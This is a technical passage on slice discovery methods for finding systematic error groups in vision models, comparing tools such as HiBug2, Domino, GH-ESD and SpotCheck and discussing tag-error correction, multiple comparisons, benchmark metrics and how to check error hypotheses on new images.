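HiBug2's image pairs might reveal something like the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but only if GPT lists it. PRIME doesn't need proposed attributes, but its tags are limited to RAM's vocabulary. Clustering can return a group that nobody has a word for yet, so it's worth running both tagging and clustering when an unusual shortcut would be harmful.

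HiBug2 also predicts error slices that are missing from the validation set, using two methods. The first takes a known error slice and replaces one of its tags with the most similar value of the same attribute, according to CLIP. The second has GPT guess from the attributes alone, with no information about the model. For the bear classifier, accuracy on the predicted slices was 7.6 per cent below overall accuracy with the first method and 18.4 per cent below with the second. GPT's better guesses suggest that many of these failures are ordinary difficulties, such as telling similar bears apart.

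### Correcting for wrong tags

The attributes can also come from people who know which conditions matter. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from an operational design domain, which is safety experts' description of the conditions in which a system has to work. To test pedestrian detection, the team, mostly at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, selected attributes from a published automotive scheme, including age, clothing colour and whether something hides the person. They chose the attributes for the CelebA faces themselves. CLIP tags each face photograph or, in street scenes, each cropped pedestrian. SliceLine, a search method for tabular data, then ranks slices of one or two attributes by their error rate and size.

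CLIP's tags are often wrong, and wrong tags hide error slices. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 per cent of people in hats and 95 per cent of everyone else. If half of the images with the tag "hat" show no hat, the measured accuracy for the tag is

$$0.5\times 60+0.5\times 95=77.5\ \text{per cent}$$

Half of the true 35-point gap has disappeared, and a method that requires a gap of 20 points would miss the slice.

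In *HiBug2*, Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags are unlikely to change a slice's average performance. That is true if 5 per cent of the tags are wrong, since the measured accuracy would then be 61.75 per cent. But when Gannamaneni and colleagues checked CLIP's tags on railway images, they estimated that only 42 per cent of pedestrians tagged "young" were young. GPT may well be a better tagger than CLIP, but a practitioner should measure this.

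The true accuracy can be recovered if one knows how reliable the tags are. Let p be the share of images with the tag that really have the attribute, and q the share of images without the tag that really lack it. Then

$$a_{\text{slice}}=\frac{q\,a_{\text{tag}}-(1-p)\,a_{\text{no tag}}}{p+q-1}$$

where a_tag and a_no tag are the measured accuracies on images with and without the tag. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.98 in the example, accuracy on the images without the tag is 94.3 per cent. The formula gives (0.98 × 77.5 − 0.5 × 94.3) / 0.48, which is the true 60 per cent.

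Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the reliability of each tag by checking 60 images. When p is 0.5, the estimate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so the corrected accuracy in the example could be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent. When p + q is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information about the attribute and the formula becomes useless, so the method discards such slices. On CelebA, this removed a slice of people with hats and pale skin, which the uncorrected search had ranked first because CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin.

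The formula also assumes that the classifier does equally well on the people in hats whom CLIP tags correctly and on those it misses. Dark or blurred photographs may be hard for both models, and the assumption didn't always hold in the team's experiments. The team derives extra terms for this case but leaves them out in practice because estimating them would take a lot of hand-labelling.

CelebA comes with attribute labels, so the team could compare the corrected figures with the true ones. They tested whether a network could recognise that each photograph shows a person. It was right 94.4 per cent of the time, and many of its mistakes were on photographs of people in hats, which it often classified as "artifact". The table shows its error rates on four of the slices.

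| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's tags | After correction | With CelebA's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The uncorrected error rate was too low for all seven top-ranked slices. The corrected rate was too high for six of them, but the average mistake fell from 16 points to 10. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. Their method recovered every weak slice on CelebA, but it also raised some false alarms. For one railway model, the corrected error rate on the worst slice was exactly 100 per cent, which may be another overestimate.

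All seven top slices consist of people in hats with a second attribute, such as "not bald" or "no glasses", that often makes little difference. Requiring every tag to be necessary, as PRIME does, would probably reduce the seven slices to one or two.

### Slices that look bad by chance

The more slices a method checks, the more will look bad by chance. Eight attributes with four values each give 32 single values, 448 pairs and 3,584 triples. If the classifier is equally accurate on all of them, a test at the 5 per cent level will still flag about 22 of the pairs and 179 of the triples. Many slices also share images, so false alarms tend to come in groups with similar names, which can make them look like a consistent pattern.

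Requiring a large gap in accuracy guards against noise only if the slices are big enough. Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of image. The chance that its accuracy on a slice is 60 per cent or less is 12 per cent for a slice of 10 images, 3 per cent for 20 images and 0.1 per cent for 50. HiBug2's minimum is 10 images, so some of its 1,086 bear slices may well be noise. Comparing each slice with the broader slices that contain it doesn't solve the problem, because a slice with low accuracy by chance will usually look worse than those too.

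PRIME's settings on the animal photographs are much stricter. If the classifier were right on 86.2 per cent of apes regardless of their tags, its accuracy would drop by 30 points on about one in 70,000 sets of 30 images. A hundred tags give about four million combinations per class, but most presumably match far fewer than 30 images.

In the HiBug experiments, Chen and colleagues took the slices where validation accuracy was at least 20 points below overall accuracy and collected new images with the same attribute values. On the new images, the gap was 24 points for retail products but only 10 for lipstick and 10 for a set of ten ImageNet classes. We would expect some shrinkage after picking the worst of many small slices. The remaining gap shows that some of the slices were real, but it is an average, so we can't tell which ones.

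The two standard corrections both use p-values. A slice's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad if the classifier did no worse there than elsewhere. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 448 pairs needs a p-value below about 0.00011 to be flagged. If a slice has 30 images and the classifier is normally right 90 per cent of the time, 7 errors are enough to flag the slice without the correction, and 11 are needed with it. A slice with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would have 12 errors on average, so a severe failure can still be flagged, but a milder one would often be missed.

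The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It keeps the slice with that p-value and all those ranked before it. If it keeps 20 of the 448 pairs, for example, the p-value of the twentieth can be as high as 0.0022. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices at or below 5 per cent, which suits a search whose results somebody will check.

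HiBug, HiBug2, PRIME and the Fraunhofer method select slices without either correction, using fixed accuracy thresholds and, except in HiBug, a minimum slice size. The Fraunhofer method needs a correction less than the others do because its nine attributes, with two values each, give only 162 slices of one or two attributes. Its minimum slice size is also 1 per cent of the data, or about 2,000 images on CelebA.

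A practitioner can also split the held-out images in two, search one half and test the best candidates on the other. With ten candidates, the Bonferroni correction on the second half covers only ten tests, however many combinations the search tried. The drawback is that each half contains fewer images of a rare group.

### Hypotheses about objects and their relations

Tagging each image as a whole works poorly for object detection, where a model draws a box around every object and labels it. A detector can miss one bicycle in a street scene and find everything else. If it misses 5 per cent of objects independently, and each image contains 20, about 64 per cent of images will contain at least one missed object, so marking whole images as right or wrong hardly narrows the search. An embedding of the whole image reflects the street more than the bicycle, so clustering the images will mostly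 group similar streets.

The Fraunhofer method avoids this problem by tagging and scoring each pedestrian separately. But tags also lose the relations between objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" could describe either a bicycle behind a person or a bicycle behind a van with a person nearby.

The method in *GH-ESD*, by researchers at Apple, therefore works with whole phrases and single objects. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". For each object or error, a vision-language model receives the image, the position of the region and the hypothesis, and has to answer yes or no. The method turns the model's internal scores for the two answers, z_yes and z_no, into a number between 0 and 1:

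$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the error rate should rise as c rises. The method sorts the regions with c above 0.5, slides a window along the sorted list and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In one example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

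Choosing the steepest window involves multiple comparisons, and one steep stretch is enough even if the error rate falls elsewhere. The researchers also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which stayed stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.77 for the slope and 0.78 for the correlation. The correlation seems the safer choice because it comes with a p-value.

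To test the method, the team built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. They collected errors from four object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object. Three researchers sorted these errors into 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to slices. The slices therefore represent real failures rather than planted ones. Precision@10 here is the share of the ten top-ranked regions that belong to an annotated slice.

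The next table gives the detection results. The team adapted FACTS by counting an image as misclassified if any box in it was wrong and extended HiBug to tag individual objects.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with GH-ESD's language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
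| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

When both use the same language model, HiBug2 is nearly as precise as GH-ESD for the top five regions but less precise further down the list. GH-ESD's larger practical advantage may be its shorter output. It returned 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model matched 74 per cent of the hypotheses to an annotated slice, compared with 36 per cent of the combinations.

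The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because the team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. A method therefore never has to separate the failures in those slices from the many other mistakes a detector makes.

GH-ESD averaged 0.805 over the 21 segmentation slices, with no other method for comparison. It scored zero on only one slice, in which the segmentation model misses surfboards on land. Of the 21, that slice is the most similar to waterbirds on land, because the object appears without its usual background.

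## How well the methods recover planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the error slices in a real dataset, so researchers test slice discovery methods on slices they plant themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built the largest test of this kind discussed here when they developed Domino. The test has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels for the images in the planted slice.

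### Planting a slice

They started from collections that already had plenty of labels: the CelebA faces, ImageNet, 377,110 chest X-rays, and 12-second EEG recordings (traces of brain activity, used here to detect seizures). For each setting they chose something to predict and then caused a failure in one of three ways:

- Rare subgroup: they removed examples until a subclass made up only 1 to 10 per cent of its class.
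- Correlation: they removed examples until the label and some other attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Wrong labels: they gave the wrong label to between 1 and 30 per cent of a subclass.

| Cause | Photographs | Chest X-rays | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Correlation | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Wrong labels | 287 | 30 | 10 |

To get a correlation of α in a set of n images, one needs roughly this many images with both the label and the attribute:

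$$n_{\text{both}}=n\,(m_y m_c+\alpha\,s_y s_c)$$

Here m_y and m_c are the shares of images with the label and with the attribute, and s_y and s_c are the standard deviations, which are 0.5 when the shares are one half. In a set of 1,000 images, half with the label and half with the attribute, a correlation of 0.8 means that 450 of the 500 images with the label also have the attribute. At a correlation of 0.2, only 300 do. The correlation in the Waterbirds training set is about 0.87, slightly stronger than the strongest planted correlations.

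The planted slice is the set of images where the label and the attribute disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a new network for every setting and kept the setting only if the network was at least 10 points less accurate on the planted slice than elsewhere.

### Why some of the models are simulated

A trained network also has failures that nobody planted. Suppose the planted slice is blond men, but the network does badly on blurred photographs too. A method that returns the blurred photographs has found a real error slice, but the test counts it as a miss.

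Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added 1,603 settings with simulated models to the existing 1,235. On photographs, a simulated model is right 40 per cent of the time inside the planted slice and 75 per cent outside it. The errors outside the slice are random, so there is probably no other error slice to find.

Methods often score higher in these easier settings than on trained networks, partly because the gap is 35 points, while a trained network needs a gap of only 10 to qualify. The main results come from the trained networks, which are closer to what a practitioner faces.

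### What Domino found

Domino found 36 per cent of the 1,235 planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 per cent. Domino still missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, even though the network had a real weakness on every one. A search that finds nothing of interest is therefore weak evidence that a model has no error slices.

The team also checked the phrases that Domino attached to the slices it found in photographs. They counted a phrase as correct if it contained the name of the planted slice or a synonym.

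| Cause | Correct phrase ranked first | Correct phrase in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

With thousands of candidate phrases, 41.0 per cent is impressive, but a correct phrase doesn't mean that the slice itself is clean. The team drew its illustrative examples from settings where the name was in the top five and more than 80 per cent of the slice's 25 top-ranked images belonged to the planted slice. Only 45 of the 520 correlation settings on photographs met both conditions, compared with 95 of the 287 wrong-label settings.

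For a spurious attribute, the phrase Domino generates may be more useful than the images in its slice. Even if the slice is a mixture, a practitioner can treat the phrase as a hypothesis and collect new images to test it.

### A simple baseline for correlations

In another experiment, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the embedding fixed and changed only the slicing method. On rare subgroups and wrong labels in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean Precision@10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But on correlation slices, Domino did worse than a much simpler baseline that groups images by their true and predicted class, the cells of the confusion matrix, without using the embedding. This baseline also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and EEG recordings.

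There is a straightforward reason for this. If a model uses the background to recognise waterbirds, the waterbirds it calls landbirds will tend to be the ones on land. Let q be the share of a class that goes against the correlation, e_in the model's error rate on those images and e_out its error rate on the rest of the class. With two classes, the share of the misclassified images that belong to the planted slice is

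$$\frac{q\,e_{\text{in}}}{q\,e_{\text{in}}+(1-q)\,e_{\text{out}}}$$

Suppose the model gets 50 per cent of the exceptions wrong and 10 per cent of the other images.

| Correlation | Exceptions in the class | Exceptions among the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 36% |

(In practice a weaker correlation would usually lead to a smaller gap in error rates too, so the first row is optimistic.)

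Anyone looking for a spurious attribute should therefore sort the errors by true and predicted class and look at each group before running a clustering method. Sorting doesn't name the attribute that the images in a group share, but captioning them can, which is roughly what Bias-to-Text does. Sorting works less well when images that break the spurious correlation are very rare, because ordinary mistakes then make up most of the group. In the earlier Waterbirds example, only three in ten misclassified waterbirds were on land when the images had the training proportions. Clustering within the group is more likely to help in such cases.

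Correlations account for 706 of the benchmark's 1,235 settings (57 per cent), and a confusion matrix finds these slices fairly well. A new method should therefore have to beat the confusion matrix on them, but the later comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Konforti and colleagues don't include that baseline.

### SpotCheck

Simulating a model's predictions is one way to be sure that it has no unplanted failures. Plumb and colleagues instead generate the images, using a framework called SpotCheck. It draws simple pictures containing squares, circles, rectangles and text in various colours, sizes and textures, and a network classifies each picture by whether it contains a square.

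To plant a slice, they choose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and give every training image with that combination the wrong label. The test images keep their correct labels. They then check that the network has learned exactly the intended failures. Its accuracy on validation images must be close to zero inside the planted slices and about 99 per cent elsewhere.

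Because the team knows all of the network's failures, they can also count false slices, meaning found slices that match no planted one. They use two measures:

- The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the method finds. Several found slices can cover one planted slice between them, since a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the problem is zebras.
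- The false discovery rate is the share of found slices that don't belong to any planted slice.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each with one to three planted slices, and compared their own method, PlaneSpot, with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, which uses decision trees. PlaneSpot was competitive with the others and in many cases better. Plumb's shorter account of SpotCheck, *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images*, reports that existing methods do relatively poorly when a model has several planted slices and that their results are sensitive to settings. Plumb and colleagues found that the trends from SpotCheck also held on 100,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard object detection dataset.

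Both weaknesses matter in practice. A real model probably has more than one failure, so a test with a single planted slice is likely to overstate how well a method works. Practitioners also have no planted slices to tune the settings against. Wang and colleagues similarly say that Domino's trade-off between embedding and errors is hard to tune.

SpotCheck is less informative about spurious attributes in particular. All its failures come from wrong labels, and the network misclassifies nearly all the images in an affected slice, whereas a network that relies on a background usually still gets many of the images whose background doesn't match their class right.

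### Later rankings

Yu and colleagues compared their method, MCSD, with three others on the 886 publicly available settings from the Domino benchmark. The correlation slices come from CelebA and the rest from ImageNet. The table gives Precision@10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
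| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

MCSD scores highest in every column. All four methods score lower on correlation slices than on slices with wrong labels. Domino is only 4 points ahead of Spotlight on correlation slices.

PlaneSpot ranks last on this test, although it did well on SpotCheck. Each test's designers also developed a method that ranked highly on it, and the two tests use different images and types of failure, so neither ranking shows which method is better in general.

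The same method can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. For rare subgroups in photographs, Domino scored 0.525 in this comparison but 0.40 when Wang and colleagues tested it against InfEmbed. For correlations, it scored 0.362 here and 0.45 in their test. The two teams may have used different benchmark settings or configured Domino differently. InfEmbed's 0.55 on correlations therefore doesn't show that it is better than MCSD, which scored 0.474, since each beat Domino by a similar margin (0.10 and 0.11) in its own team's experiment.

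Konforti and colleagues published a newer comparison at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers four datasets:

- Waterbirds, with landbirds on water and waterbirds on land as the planted slices.
- CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a face is male or female. Blond men are one of the planted slices.
- MetaShift, photographs of cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The planted slices are cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
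- MNIST-Sum, pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up. Most pairs of ones are red, and the planted slices are the pairs of ones that aren't red and the rare pairs of twos.

Precision@10 on ordinary networks, averaged over five runs, was as follows.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
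| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

K-means clusters the embeddings without any information about errors. On Waterbirds, four slices of randomly chosen images would score about 0.07, so k-means and Spotlight did no better than chance.

These numbers come from a team with a competing method, and some of the team's choices affect the older methods' results. They chose the number of slices by Silhouette score, which gave Domino four slices on Waterbirds instead of its usual 25. They gave HiBug2 correct attribute labels instead of GPT's tags. This should have helped HiBug2, but they also had it search all the classes together.

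The paper's own method, CB-SLICE, isn't in the table because it works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "black bill" and then compute the class from those. On two such models for Waterbirds, CB-SLICE scored 0.78 and 0.83, while Domino scored 0.72 and 0.62. These two models also misclassified more of the waterbirds on land, getting 47.7 and 63.6 per cent right, compared with 75.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

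The planted slice on CelebA may not be an error slice at all. The ordinary network was right on 95.6 per cent of blond men and 98.9 per cent of other men, a gap of about 3 points.

The published accuracies also give a rough estimate of how well the confusion matrix would have done on Waterbirds. About 27 per cent of the waterbirds that the ordinary network classified as landbirds were on land, and about 62 per cent of the landbirds that it classified as waterbirds were on water. Ten random images from each group would therefore give an average precision of about 0.44. Domino's 0.53 is higher, but its scores varied by about 0.09 between runs.

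### The best of many slices

To compute Precision@10, the experimenters match each planted slice to whichever found slice fits it best:

$$\text{Precision@10}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max_{j}\frac{\text{images of planted slice } i \text{ in the top ten of found slice } j}{10}$$

where t is the number of planted slices. Taking the maximum makes the score higher than it looks. Suppose a planted group makes up 20 per cent of the images, and a useless method returns 20 slices of randomly chosen images. The average slice has two planted images in its top ten, but some have four or five by luck, and the score counts only the luckiest one. If F(k) is the probability that a random set of ten contains at most k planted images, the expected score for m random slices is

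$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(1-F(k)^m\big)$$

For 20 slices this comes to about 0.45 instead of 0.20. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

| Planted group's share of the images | 1 random slice | 5 random slices | 20 random slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore be excellent or close to worthless, depending on the size of the planted group and the number of slices. It is a good result on Waterbirds, where the two planted slices make up 4.2 and 1.2 per cent of Konforti and colleagues' validation images. It would mean much less for a weak correlation in the Domino benchmark, which has many exceptions. At a correlation of 0.2 in a balanced dataset, 40 per cent of the images in each class are exceptions.

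Counting successes above a high threshold is safer than averaging the scores. If the planted group makes up 20 per cent of the images, the chance that at least one of 20 random slices has eight or more planted images in its top ten is about 0.2 per cent. The chance rises to 22 per cent if the group makes up 40 per cent, so a high threshold isn't a complete solution.

Random slices are also too weak a baseline for a method that uses the model's errors. A fairer baseline would shuffle the images among the found slices, but only within the same cell of the confusion matrix, and compute the score the same way. Any advantage the method still had over this baseline would have to come from the embedding.

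### Chest X-rays with reports

A recent study of chest X-rays illustrates the problem. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and the scanner's metadata as well as the images. They planted three failures:

- Correlation: a classifier for collapsed lungs, trained on data where images without a collapse tended to show supporting devices such as tubes.
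- Rare view: a classifier for enlarged hearts, trained on data where only 2 per cent of the positive images were taken from the side.
- Label noise: a classifier for any abnormal finding, trained with 30 per cent of the positive frontal images mislabelled.

The experiment ran 100 times for each failure, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The planted group made up 20 per cent of the test images. Domino returned up to five slices, and the score was the Precision@10 of the best one. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

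| Embedding | Correlation | Rare view | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

For the correlation, every embedding beats the baseline, but the comparison favors Domino because its score is the best of up to five slices, while the baseline is a single average over all the errors. Keeping the better of just two random sets of ten misclassified images would give an expected score of about 0.56, almost the same as Domino's 0.567 with images alone. The clustering may have contributed very little here, which agrees with the earlier finding that a confusion matrix is hard to beat on correlations.

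For the rare view, by contrast, even the best of five random sets of errors would score only about 0.47, well below 0.621. The very high scores with metadata are less surprising, since the metadata records the view.

Label noise was the hardest case. Domino did no better than the baseline with images alone, and more than half of the runs with metadata alone produced no valid slice. Scores improved when Liu and colleagues increased the planted group from 20 to 30 per cent of the test images. In a single preliminary run, they clustered only the misclassified images within each class, and precision more than doubled for every embedding except metadata alone. CB-SLICE also clusters only misclassified images.

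The words the method extracted were more convincing than the slices. It compares the reports and metadata of the misclassified images in a slice with those of correctly classified images from the same class. For the correlation it returned words like "tube" and "line", and for the rare view "lateral". For label noise it returned "portable", which is relevant because portable machines take frontal X-rays. The baseline returned only "normal". As with Domino's phrases, an impure slice can still suggest the right hypothesis.

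### What Precision@10 leaves out

The top ten images in a slice are weak evidence about the rest of it. Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole matched slice belonged to the planted one. Domino's figure fell from 0.53 for the top ten to 0.05 for the whole slice on Waterbirds, and from 0.44 to 0.14 on MNIST-Sum. On MetaShift it fell less, from 0.75 to 0.58. A good top ten may be enough for naming the attribute, but giving the group extra weight in retraining requires the whole slice to be reasonably pure.

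A pure slice can still cover very little of the planted one. If a model fails on 300 photographs of blond men and a method returns a slice containing only 12 of them, its Precision@10 is 1.0 although it has found 4 per cent of the group. Those 12 may all show elderly men, and the practitioner would conclude that the problem is age. SpotCheck's discovery rate guards against this by requiring the found slices to cover enough of the planted one.

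False slices don't lower the score either. A method that returns one perfect slice and 19 useless ones gets 1.0. The experimenters can pick out the right slice because they know what was planted, but a practitioner would have to look through 200 images and decide which of 20 apparent patterns is real. Returning more slices can even raise the score, as the calculation for random slices shows. SpotCheck's false discovery rate accounts for false slices, but only in configurations where the method found at least one planted slice.

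Failures that nobody planted are the hardest to account for. When a benchmark uses a trained network, a method loses points for returning them. Yu and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from existing labels may overlook patterns that the labels don't describe. CelebA's 40 attributes cover things like hair colour and make-up, and ImageNet's subclasses are kinds of object. Someone had already identified and named all of these, unlike a copyright tag or a scanner's logo, so a method's score on these benchmarks may be a poor guide to its chance of finding such a tag or logo.

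## Checking a slice description on new images

Suppose a classifier gets 80 per cent of all giraffe photographs right, and also 80 per cent of the 200 that show a giraffe beside a fence. The fence makes no difference to accuracy, but the classifier still gets 40 of those 200 photographs wrong. A method that looks for similar misclassified images can show a user 20 of them, and the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier does worse on giraffes beside fences.

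We can call this the selection effect. The description covers all 200 images, but the slice contains only some of them, and the method favoured errors when it picked them. If a is the model's accuracy on the whole group, and an error is w times as likely as a correctly classified image to end up in the slice, the accuracy in the slice is about

$$a_{\text{slice}}=\frac{a}{a+w\,(1-a)}$$

Let w be how many times more likely an image is to end up in the slice if the model misclassifies it. The accuracy within the slice is 29 per cent if the group's true accuracy is 80 per cent and w = 10, but also if the true accuracy is 50 per cent and w = 2.5. Nobody knows w in practice, so we can't use the accuracy within a slice to infer how the model does on the group the slice seems to represent. Measuring that requires collecting images that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right.

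### How often people's hypotheses are correct

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran this check on descriptions written by people. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to recognise objects in MS-COCO photographs, and planted no errors. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and looked for groups of photographs in which the model missed the object. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 slices.

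The 15 participants were computing students who knew some machine learning. Each described 12 slices, and three people described each slice, so the study produced 180 hypotheses. Before starting on a class, participants saw 40 random images from it and the model's accuracy on the whole class. For each slice, they saw its top 20 images with the errors outlined in red, wrote one description to fit as many of the images as possible, and marked the ones it fitted. They didn't know which method had produced the slice.

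To test a hypothesis, the team ranked the images of that class by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to the phrase "a photo of" followed by the object's name. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 points. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

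| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The ranking stayed the same when the team varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points. Favouritism is unlikely to explain Domino's lead, since PlaneSpot is the team's own method.

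Participants found PlaneSpot slices about as easy to describe as Domino slices, and their descriptions fitted about as many images, yet half of their PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong. Across both methods, the number of images that matched a description had almost no correlation with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions, so even a description that fits most of a slice needs to be checked on new images. Johnson and colleagues think the selection effect is responsible, because a method can fill a slice with very similar errors from a group on which the model does fine.

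People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent, all three descriptions were different. The scoring favoured agreement, because the team treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did. It makes sense to ask two or three people to describe a slice separately and to test each description as its own hypothesis.

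### How far the percentages depend on the test

The study was small and covered only student participants, one small model, and five kinds of everyday object. A radiologist looking at X-rays might form better hypotheses, or might be more confident in wrong ones. The significance tests treated the hypotheses as independent although each participant wrote twelve, so the p-values are probably too low. The 44 dropped hypotheses include any that described groups too rare to collect 15 images of, which is common with spurious attributes.

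The largest uncertainty comes from how the team collected the images. They tried three versions of the test.

| Matching images | Comparison | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | 100 images closest to the class name | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Closest to the description | Whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Closer to the description than to the class name | Whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% |

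Domino comes first in every version, but its share of correct hypotheses ranges from 53 to 89 per cent. One reason is that CLIP seems to give higher scores to clear, typical views of an object. The model being tested recognised broccoli in 58 per cent of all the broccoli photographs but in 88 per cent of the 100 closest to "a photo of broccoli". If it were right on 65 per cent of the images matching a hypothesis, its accuracy would be 7 points above its accuracy on all the broccoli photographs but 23 points below its accuracy on the closest 100.

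The test can also go wrong because the matching images came from the same test set as the slices, so they may have included some that participants had already seen. Suppose 12 of 40 matching images are errors from the slice itself and the model gets 80 per cent of the other 28 right. The measured accuracy is then 56 per cent, which is low enough for a false hypothesis to pass.

Images from a different source avoid this problem. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used LAION-5B, five billion captioned images from the web, to test the descriptions that Domino generates automatically. They ran Domino on two ImageNet classifiers for six classes, including bananas, brooms and candles. Useless descriptions, such as "a photo of setup by banana", made up 61.6 per cent of the total when the language model BERT supplied the phrases and 33.3 per cent when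 the captioner OFA did. For each of the other descriptions, the team labelled 50 matching web images if they could find any. The table gives the share of these images that the classifiers got wrong, and includes results for descriptions that people found with AdaVision, the team's own tool.

| Images | ViT-H/14 (a very large network) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
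| Domino's descriptions, from BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino's descriptions, from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues call Domino's error rates close to the baseline, which is a little harsh. The networks failed on images matching Domino's descriptions 5 to 10 percentage points more often than on ordinary web photographs of the same classes, so the descriptions do pick out somewhat harder images. But the average margin is below 10 points, so most of the descriptions probably don't identify error slices. For example, the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but the larger network got 90 per cent of the matching images right.

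### A procedure for the check

A practitioner can test a hypothesis in five steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis precisely enough for someone else to sort images by it.
2. Collect candidate images without looking at the model's answers, and leave out every image from the slice.
3. Label by hand whether each image belongs to the class and matches the hypothesis.
4. Run the model, and compare its accuracy on the matching images with its accuracy on images of the same class from the same source.
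5. Look for counterexamples.

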